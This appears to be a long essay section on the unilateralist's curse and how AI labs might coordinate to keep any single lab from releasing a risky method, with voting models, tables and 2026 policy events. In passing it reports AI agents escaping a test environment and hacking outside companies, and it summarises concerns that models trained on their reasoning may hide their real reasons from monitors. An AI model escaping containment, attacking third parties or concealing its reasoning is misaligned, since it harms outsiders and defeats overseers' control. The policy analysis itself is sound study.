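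Separating opinion from action protects the group's judgement as well as the individual's freedom to disagree. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that a group needs members who seriously consider that it may be wrong, and that pressure to conform discourages them. If everyone adopts the majority view before voting, the vote contains little more information than one person's opinion. But the separation may be hard to maintain, because people have less reason to work out a conclusion carefully if they never expect to act on it.

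Deference can require doing what one believes is wrong because others believe it is right. This may seem odd, but Bostrom and colleagues compare it in their working paper with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that people should normally accept an authority if following its directives makes them more likely to do what they already have reason to do. A lab that wants to publish only beneficial methods can accept a vote on the same grounds if the vote is right more often than the lab is, and it does not need to hold any particular moral theory to do so.

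### Rules for deferring in action

One norm is to follow existing laws, customs and institutions, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone followed them. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for possible misuse and take outside advice. This norm is easy to adopt because people already accept the institutions. It works less well across borders because, where no international rule exists, each lab follows its own country's law, and the most permissive country in effect decides for the world.

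Institutions may also have developed to deal with a different problem. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) imagines a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist can safely pass it on because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. He contrasts the chemist with scientists who altered flu viruses that could have caused a disaster if they had escaped. When challenged, the scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. These checks suit ordinary research but not research with a small risk of catastrophe. A lab that relies on peer review to decide whether an AI method is safe to publish is more like the flu researchers than the chemist, since reviewers mainly check whether a method works.

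Where no suitable institution exists, actors can create a procedure. American microbiologists did so in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar the following year could agree on guidelines. They agreed by consensus. Under Bostrom and colleagues' second norm, actors should instead push for a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, accept the result and encourage the others to accept it too.

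The third norm is for actors who cannot organise a vote. Each should act only if it expects that a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. This requires no communication, but its success depends on how well actors can guess each other's opinions.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a deliberately arbitrary rule to show how little a rule needs in order to work. Everyone leaves the decision to the tallest person able to take the step. Because only one person's estimate counts, adding more people no longer makes a harmful step more likely. The rule does not correct the tallest person's errors, and hardly anyone would accept it.

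The rule works because height is unrelated to optimism. Letting the lab that has worked longest on a method decide whether to release it would look more sensible but bring back much of the curse, because the labs that think best of a method will tend to work on it longest.

### How the rules compare

Bostrom and colleagues calculated the expected payoff of several rules for five actors. A majority vote came close to what the actors would achieve if they knew every initiative's true value. "Tallest decides" nearly matched the more complicated method in which each actor applies a raised threshold to its own estimate. The next table gives figures for the same rules when true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

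| How the five actors decide | A harmful initiative (−1) goes ahead | A good one (+1) is lost | Average gain per initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8.0% | 5.2% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.36 |
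| They know the true value | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

Letting an arbitrary member decide achieves half the improvement that a vote does. Most of the damage from the curse therefore comes from giving every actor a separate chance to go ahead, so any rule that removes those chances helps a lot.

Averaging does slightly better than voting in the table because it uses the strength of each opinion. But a vote is safer when someone may be badly wrong. Suppose five actors estimate an initiative's value at −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3 and +6. The average is +0.64, so the group would go ahead because of one estimate, even though the other four actors are opposed. In a vote, the initiative loses four to one, and would lose by the same margin if the fifth estimate were +600. A vote in effect follows the middle estimate, here −0.5, which an extreme opinion cannot move, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Neither rule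 corrects a mistake that all the actors share.

### Who should vote?

Under Bostrom and colleagues' voting norms, only people able to take the step can vote. They are often fairly easy to identify, but this rule can leave out others with good reasons to object. In one example, three actors could take a step that would affect millions of people. Two of the three favour it, but almost everyone else affected thinks it would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the vote might include everyone affected, or everyone competent to judge, but they leave the question open.

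A vote can be far more likely to approve a harmful step if it excludes people who gave up the ability to take that step because they thought it unwise. Suppose ten labs could have developed a method worth −1, and only the five with the highest estimates of its value did. A vote among those five would wrongly approve the method about 20% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a vote among all ten with six votes needed.

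Even people who agree that experts should vote may disagree about who the experts are. For its 2026 survey *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers and the wider public on an online forum. On the forum, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the researchers were almost evenly divided. The two groups also leaned in opposite directions on whether preventing vast future suffering deserved more work than preventing human extinction. A commenter objected that about five of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of AI systems, and so did not represent the field, a criticism CaML accepted.

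Researchers are better placed to judge whether a method would speed up AI, but their expertise gives them no special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. It may help to treat these as separate questions, because a vote among labs could settle the first reasonably well and still have little authority over the second.

There is also a case for excluding some actors from a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a vote, but the fifth wants to vote and then do as it likes. Counting its vote would let it influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom, and excluding it might encourage nations to honour the result.

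One such defector greatly weakens the agreement but does not make it worthless. If the project is worth −1 and the fifth nation follows its own estimate, the chance that the project wrongly goes ahead is about 17%, compared with 3.1% if all five honour the vote and 57.8% if they all decide alone.

### Misjudging what others think

Actors who only imagine a vote may get the result wrong. People tend to assume that others agree with them, and if every actor always did so, the third norm would have no effect. Suppose an initiative is worth −1, and each of five actors has an even chance of guessing the majority view correctly and otherwise assumes that the others share their own view. The chance of a wrongful start is then about 34%, which is much lower than the 57.8% without the norm but far higher than with a real vote.

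Researchers can also overestimate their colleagues' caution. In 2024 the company AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about the field's opinions. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, most disagreed that alignment research should stop if it had some chance of advancing AI capabilities. But they wrongly expected their colleagues to see safety work and capabilities work as incompatible. A researcher who imagined a vote on publishing safety work that might advance capabilities might therefore have held back when a real vote would have approved it.

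The same researchers guessed the field's ranking of research directions very accurately, so knowing little about one another doesn't fully explain their poor guesses elsewhere. A parallel survey of about 250 people in the effective altruism movement suggests one explanation. They expected the movement to consider AI risk one of the most promising causes, but on average they rated global health and animal welfare higher. AE Studio noticed that the guesses matched the distribution of funding better than they matched members' opinions. People may infer what a community thinks from where its money goes. If so, an imagined vote could give extra weight to the few large funders.

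### When asking spreads the idea

Consulting others can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The working paper gives the example of a few experts who know how to make HIV spread through the air. Outsiders cannot properly judge whether to release this knowledge without learning it, but sharing it with them would already largely release it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. The imagined vote has to be about releasing the secret in the real world, where most people don't know it, because if everyone already knew it, release would do no further harm and voters might reasonably approve it.

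An AI lab can often consult others more easily, because it can describe a method's effects without explaining how the method works. It could ask other labs whether they would publish something that makes models easier to inspect and cuts the cost of training by a tenth. Competitors may still learn from the question that such a method exists and is worth looking for.

If the lab has to reveal more, consulting others can make a harmful release more likely unless they first agree to honour a vote. Suppose one lab alone knows a method whose publication would be worth −1. It will wrongly publish 15.9% of the time. If it tells four other labs and each then follows its own judgement, the chance that somebody publishes rises to 57.8%. If all five agree, before the lab reveals anything, to honour a majority vote, the chance falls to 3.1%. Scher recommends making such an agreement in advance.

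### Peer checks, criticism and bargaining

Some measures require less coordination. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends first asking how likely it is that others have already had the same idea. If they have, a would-be unilateralist should find out why nobody acted on it, since the others may have seen a danger. Scher adds that they may approve of the step but think someone else is better placed to take it, in which case their restraint is no reason to stop. If nobody else has had the idea, it is worth asking why not.

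The essay also recommends red teaming, which means having people search a plan for flaws before anyone carries it out. They can check its assumptions, evaluate it by a second method, or imagine that it has failed and explain why. For the essay's ten organisations, inside and outside criticism together cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, which raises the chance of avoiding a harmful step from about 35% to about 74%. Inside criticism alone cuts the error rate to 7% and raises that chance to only about 48%.

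These figures assume that the organisations' remaining errors are independent, as they might be if each had its own critics. Sharing critics could be safer. Suppose all ten send a harmful proposal to the same critics, who have a 70% chance of seeing the flaw and convincing everyone. Each organisation's error rate is again 3%, but the chance that the whole group avoids the mistake is about 80%, because only one review can fail. Shared critics would also have a lot of power over good proposals.

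An actor that cannot consult anyone can require more confidence or a larger expected benefit before it acts alone. It can also act later than it thinks best, since the first actor to move has often moved too early. The essay does not specify how much more confidence or benefit to require. With ten actors and an initiative whose true value is −1, raising the required expected benefit from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of a wrongful start from 82% to 21%, but also prevents some good initiatives.

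Bargaining can help when actors want different things. In the essay's example, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both would rather work patiently with experts than have the two campaigns run at once, so they can agree to drop both and do that instead. An actor could also give up one unilateral step in return for influence over another decision. But bargaining can reward threats. If labs pay a rival to keep a method private, others have a reason to announce that they are about to publish something.

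### Choosing for others and stating beliefs in advance

Ngo proposes two further norms in *What just happened?*. The first, his answer to the replacement argument, is to choose as if on behalf of many more people than oneself. He argues that others may copy the decision or reach it by similar reasoning, and that it helps to set norms for the field. He also argues that underestimating one's influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it, because people who underestimate it make choices that matter more than they realise.

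In the model of the curse, this norm leads to the same caution as the more mathematical approach. A lab that chooses only for itself may see no harm in publishing whenever its estimate is above zero. If it chooses a rule for all five labs, it will see that a threshold of zero gains an average of 0.21 per initiative, while a threshold of 1.13 gains 0.33. Ngo would rather people applied the norm too widely than too narrowly, but admits it is a blunt tool for someone in an unusual position.

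The second norm is that anyone making a complicated decision should state in advance the beliefs it depends on. They should admit it if events disprove one of those beliefs, and say so publicly if they come to rely on different ones. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had said publicly that he did not intend Anthropic to advance AI capabilities, its staff and outsiders could have responded better when the company began to do so. Ngo prefers statements by individuals, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement.

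Stating beliefs makes it harder for a lab to replace each failed justification with a new one and gives others something definite to check, though it does not prevent the lab's first mistake. The beliefs must be specific enough to be proven wrong. "This will help safety" is too vague because almost any outcome would be consistent with it. A lab could instead state that "at least two other labs will use this method to inspect their models within a year."

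### One lab, several answers

Suppose a lab, Alder, has developed a training method that seems to make models easier to understand but also makes training a tenth cheaper, which could speed up AI. Four other labs have the same method and could publish it too. Alder estimates the value of publication at +0.9, on the scale where a typical error is 1. The other labs' estimates are +0.2, +0.1, −0.8 and −1.4, but Alder does not know these at first.

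| Norm | What Alder does | Can it follow the norm alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its own estimate | Publishes, because +0.9 is above zero | Yes |
| Follow existing institutions | Gets no answer, because no law or review process covers the risk | Yes, but the curse disappears only if all labs do the same |
| Apply a raised threshold | Holds back, because +0.9 is below 1.13 | Yes, though the threshold assumes that the others use it too |
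| Imagine a vote | Holds back, because it wrongly expects three labs to object | Yes |
| Hold a vote | Publishes, because three of the five labs are in favour | No, the others must vote and accept the result |
| Act on the average estimate | Holds back, because the average is −0.2 | No, the others must share honest estimates |
| Let an arbitrary lab decide | Holds back, if that lab's estimate is −0.8 | No, the other labs must stay out of it |

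The real vote and the average disagree because two of the labs in favour barely support publication, while the two opponents object strongly. If everyone's estimate is honest and equally reliable, the average is the better guide. Given the earlier assumptions about true values and errors, publication has only about a one in three chance of being good. If an opponent is exaggerating to keep a commercial advantage, the vote is more trustworthy.

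Alder can find out which is more likely by asking the two opponents for their reasons. One of them may have tested the method and found that the cost savings grow with the size of the model, which should change Alder's estimate. If they have no such evidence, Alder might offer to publish the results on understanding models but leave out the details that make training cheaper. Outside critics could check whether other developers could work out those details from the paper.

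Whatever Alder decides, it can state the assumptions behind its decision. If it publishes, it might say that rivals already have other ways to save as much on training, and promise to keep its next such method private if this proves wrong.

A lab can follow many of these norms alone, but doing so may achieve little. If the method is really worth −1 and only Alder raises its threshold to 1.13, the chance that Alder wrongly publishes falls from 15.9% to 1.6%, but the chance that at least one of the five labs publishes falls only from 57.8% to about 51%. If all five labs use that threshold, the chance that at least one publishes falls to 8%.

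## Can labs coordinate so that no single one decides?

When Alder raised its own threshold, the risk of a harmful release barely fell, because the other four labs could still publish. Reducing the risk substantially requires all five to hold back, and each will want some assurance that the others are doing so. By coordinating, the labs can agree on a shared procedure for deciding, a way to check that everyone follows the result, and a penalty for breaking the agreement.

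### What a pact can add

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes one possible procedure, a coordinated pause. A lab whose model fails a safety test tells its competitors, and they all stop developing models of that type until they have dealt with the danger.

The number of failed tests needed to trigger the pause greatly affects how often labs stop needlessly. Suppose five labs independently test similar models. Each has a 60% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none. If one alarm stops all five, the labs catch 99% of real dangers but stop needlessly in 23% of cases where there is no danger. If they require two alarms, they catch 91% of real dangers and stop needlessly in only 2% of cases where there is none.

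Checking compliance matters because labs have reasons to break a pact. Suppose five labs have agreed not to take a step worth −1, and their estimates of its value have the usual errors. Each would gain something it values at 0.5 by taking the step anyway. A lab that breaks the pact loses 3 on the same scale, perhaps through cancelled contracts, but only if it is caught.

| Chance of catching a lab that breaks the pact | Chance that at least one lab takes the harmful step |
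|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% |
| 10% | 69.6% |
| 50% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 0.3% |

A severe penalty does little to deter labs that expect to avoid detection. Outsiders can see when a lab publishes a method, but a lab can use a forbidden training method internally for months without their knowledge. A pact about how labs train their models therefore needs inspectors.

### Why agreement is hard

If a pact requires every lab to join, any one of them can block it. A pact among five labs is much easier to reach if only four have to join, but one lab may then stay outside it.

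The risk depends largely on which lab stays out of the pact. In the earlier example, the nation that ignored the vote was no more optimistic than the others, and the chance of a harmful project was about 17%. But a lab that refuses to join a safety pact may well be the one that sees the least danger. If the most optimistic of the five labs always stays out, the chance of a harmful step is 57.8%, the same as without a pact.

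Commercial rivalry creates a separate problem, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of four labs adds one point of risk for everyone by working at full speed, and gains something it values as much as a 1.5-point fall in risk. A lab that slows down alone gives up a gain worth 1.5 points to avoid one point of risk, so none of them slows down. Each lab then faces four points of risk for a gain worth 1.5. Better estimates would not change this, so the labs need a commitment they can enforce.

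### Pacing the Frontier

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its website later listed 1,171, and on 29 July Nolan reported that the total had passed 1,200 (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

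The signers included Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman and Jan Leike, who had worked on RLHF, signed too. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

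A lab can slow down alone for a while. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. But the pause did not restrain its rivals.

Signing commits nobody to support a pause at any particular time, but the signatures convey information. Schulman wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The list is weaker evidence of what most employees think, because the signers chose themselves.

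### The statements of 12 September

Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei feared AI systems would improve themselves faster than companies could learn to control them. He also cited the attacks by OpenAI's agents.

The heads of rival labs responded the same day, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

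None of them specified a speed. Altman said progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Outsiders cannot check such a promise, because they don't know how fast the lab would otherwise have gone. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to check.

Amodei's most concrete proposal was for labs to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. These evaluators could greatly improve the chance of catching a lab that broke a pact. But their proposed role is to monitor the labs, which have not yet agreed on a common limit to check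 for.

Amodei also thought that US labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He considered several international agreements that might ease this constraint. The easiest to agree on would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

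### What followed

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, so at least one large developer may stay outside any pact. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the public would know they were only after regulation that favoured them. This is a poor test of their sincerity, because a lab that wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to do so alone.

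On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs treat the public statements of 12 September as the main evidence of an unlawful deal, and the July statement as an early sign of it (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

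A week later, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a test environment again. OpenAI was responding to its own failure, and the pause did not bind other labs. Companies continued to release new models that autumn. Nobody had promised a particular pace, and the four labs do not appear to have agreed on one since.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signer can therefore decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

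The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence is harder to interpret than Meta's, because Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace eight weeks earlier. Labs outside the agreement can still take any step that its members give up.

The incident alerts may be the most useful part. A lab that learns what went wrong elsewhere can correct its estimate of the danger, which helps even if the lab never agrees to slow down. Alerts help less when a lab already understands the danger and goes ahead for commercial reasons.

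### Keeping reasoning readable

Two other joint efforts concern particular techniques rather than the general pace of AI. The first is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A chain of thought is a model's written reasoning, which people can read to check what it is doing.

Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could accidentally lose this safeguard. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to hide its real reasons. Developers might also switch to designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words. The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and take them into account when training and releasing models.

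This comes close to asking labs not to abandon a safer paradigm, but the paper set no minimum level of readability, and a lab that ignored its advice would face no penalty. Labs have done some of the research it called for, including a November 2026 OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, but reasoning has still become less reliable as a safeguard.

A binding agreement might bar labs from releasing a model that scored below a set minimum on a shared test. Outside testers would need to see the model's full reasoning, which labs often show customers only in summary. The labs would also have to decide what to do if a better model failed the test even though nobody had trained it to hide anything.

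### Restricting cryptography findings

The second effort concerns weaknesses that AI has found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

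This is more specific than the other statements, because the two companies say they have already limited who can see particular results. Those limits may prevent one careless or overconfident employee from releasing the results. But outsiders cannot easily check the limits, and a third lab that finds the same weaknesses has made no such commitment. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, argued that month that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

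Even temporary secrecy can be worthwhile if engineers use the time to repair vulnerable systems. Suppose three other labs each have a 10% chance per month of finding the same weakness. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is then 85%. On these assumptions, secrecy would probably last only a few months, and its value would depend on how much engineers could fix in that time.

### What antitrust law allows

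Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

An agreement to pause is legally risky because it can look like competitors agreeing to produce less, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but also thinks a court could easily see it as a restriction on output. A lab that decides on its own to pause avoids this problem because it has made no agreement.

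The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit draw the same line. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But the July signers said that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, labs that want to slow down together need the government's help.

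An agreement to avoid one technique is probably easier to defend, because it can work like a technical standard. If labs agreed to keep reasoning readable, they could still compete on price, speed and quality. But companies can use such agreements to avoid costly improvements. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. A ban could also shut out a competitor whose product depended on the banned technique.

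A safety motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. One respondent in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of antitrust experts, pointed to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in the National Society of Professional Engineers case. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Labs might do better to argue that a pact improves competition, for example by giving customers products they can trust.

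Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation even when a court would allow it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would bring antitrust scrutiny.

### Proposed remedies

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" suggests that the companies want to keep out competitors.

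Other officials were suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. But an exemption had some support in Congress. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

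Felstead proposes several more limited changes:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that joint research gets the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.
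- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could bring back and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against withdrawing them.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them how it views a particular plan.

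Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and published a selection of unnamed answers, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

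Guidance may be enough for labs that want to share test results or warn each other about incidents. It would give a pause less protection, because government approval does not prevent private lawsuits such as the one from September. Labs that planned to enforce a pause on one another would probably want Congress to change the law first.

### Which arrangements could stop one lab?

| Arrangement | What participants have to do | Could it stop one optimistic lab? |
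|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | No, it expresses a view |
| Statements of 12 September | Nothing specific | No, they express a view |
| Evaluators inside labs | Give outsiders access | Not alone, but they could reveal a broken pact |
| Paris Call | Allow some outside testing and share alerts | No, it sets no common limit |
| Paper on readable reasoning | Nothing, since it only gives advice | No, it expresses a view |
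| Cryptography statement | Restrict access to certain findings | It may stop a leak from either company, but not a third lab |
| Coordinated pause with inspectors and penalties | Stop when the agreed alarm is raised | Yes, if the lab is a member and the penalty is large enough |

Only the last arrangement would reliably stop a member that wanted to go ahead, and the labs have not adopted it. The physicists of 1940 had an easier task, because Gregory Breit could stop a paper by persuading a few journal editors. AI labs can release models and results on their own, so a similar control would have to apply to something they cannot easily supply themselves, such as advanced chips or data-centre space.

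## When should an actor go ahead although others disagree?

No agreement yet prevents a lab from going ahead, so an actor that disagrees with the rest of the field still has to decide for itself whether to do so. The principle of conformity allows it to go ahead if the case is good enough. Critics object that people who defied the majority have often done good, that a majority can be self-interested or mistaken, and that waiting has downsides too.

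### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. Much of what people now call progress began with individuals whose contemporaries would have opposed them. The 2013 working paper gives the example of Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues call this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 article keeps the objection but leaves Galileo out.

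According to a footnote in the working paper, Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. This is a fair reply, but the same reasoning would also exclude many other real disputes.

Another reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme. That would leave open whether acting alone did more good or harm overall. If nine acts out of ten do one unit of harm each and the tenth does 20 units of good, the result is 11 units of net good. If the tenth does only five units of good, the result is four units of net harm, though people might remember that success just as fondly.

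They also suggest that people in the past were far too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. In the earlier model of five actors, suppose fear of punishment already stops everyone from acting on an estimate below 1.13, the best threshold. If the actors then add the same correction again, they act only on estimates above 2.26. They miss 58% of initiatives worth +1, and the average gain falls from 0.33 to 0.21, the same as if they had never been cautious. The working paper also discusses this kind of mistake, in which people correct one bias but leave another that had been offsetting it.

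It therefore matters whether the old pressures still operate. Bostrom and colleagues think they have weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality and for being first. David Hornbein disagrees in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020), pointing to people's reflex to conform, loyalty to friends, and punishments ranging from execution to loss of funding. Both could be right about different actors. A lab that announces a powerful new method may gain customers and investment, while an employee who says the method is unsafe may lose their job.

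The working paper's last reply, which the article omits, is that past defiance of authority may have turned out well by luck. A gambler who makes 100 independent even-money bets, each with a 40% chance of winning, will come out ahead only about 2% of the time. If all 100 bets depend on the same event, the chance is 40%. Centuries of defying authority may likewise have amounted to one large bet on science and innovation, which happened to succeed. If so, past success is little reason to be less cautious now.

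Hornbein's examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. These cases are poor evidence about the curse, because Schindler and Tubman opposed people with different aims, and Petrov's decision prevented a drastic step. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, fits better, because his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing and stop if it did not help.

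Hornbein argues that anyone who wants to stop a step should name the specific harm it would do, since a general rule against acting alone would slow progress everywhere. This is good advice when people can foresee the harm, but a general habit of caution is most useful when nobody can yet describe what will go wrong. In 1859, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

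### Where institutions catch mistakes

In his 2016 reply, Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but asks where it matters in practice. An entrepreneur who pursues an idea that everyone else thinks is worthless will probably fail, but society may still benefit from having many people try, because the market rejects most bad ideas and keeps the few good ones. The curse therefore gives entrepreneurs a reason for caution, but it is a poor reason for society to discourage them.

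Going ahead despite disagreement works only if something stops the bad ideas in time. Armstrong gives leaded petrol as a counterexample. Governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to regulate pollution, so the fuel's designer should have taken much more care. He also distinguishes between large and small technology companies. A large company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it, even if it does harm, so the company should not rely on its own first judgement.

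Armstrong wrote that future AI would combine all three conditions that call for extra caution: a small chance of disaster, weak regulation and new technology. His reply therefore supports acting alone in much of ordinary life but gives an AI lab little support for doing so.

### Who benefits from conformity?

Conformity can also help powerful groups act together. The working paper describes a hypothetical cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. If each boss defers to the others, the cartel survives, and everyone else is worse off. The bosses may even believe that they serve the common good.

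Daniel Ellsberg is a more realistic case. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. The people most likely to favour publication, such as opponents of the war, would have had no vote because they had no access.

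The 2016 article keeps Ellsberg but moves him into the historical objection, and it drops the mafia bosses and the separate discussion of power. This weakens the argument. History may have proved Ellsberg right, but his colleagues' own interests were also a reason not to defer to them. As a commenter on Hornbein's post points out, most of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. They had an interest in secrecy, so their restraint was poor evidence about the common good.

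Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Outsiders who supported him could still reasonably oppose other disclosures. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew. Its staff argued that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Like Ellsberg, they were challenging a powerful group, but they released knowledge that could help other countries build the weapon.

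The objection about power is therefore a better argument for revealing what a powerful group has done, or what risks it is taking, than for spreading a dangerous ability. In AI, a few companies sell most of the leading models and would lose money if a serious flaw became public. If they all want such a flaw kept secret, a researcher who has found it has little reason to defer to them.

### When the majority shares a mistake

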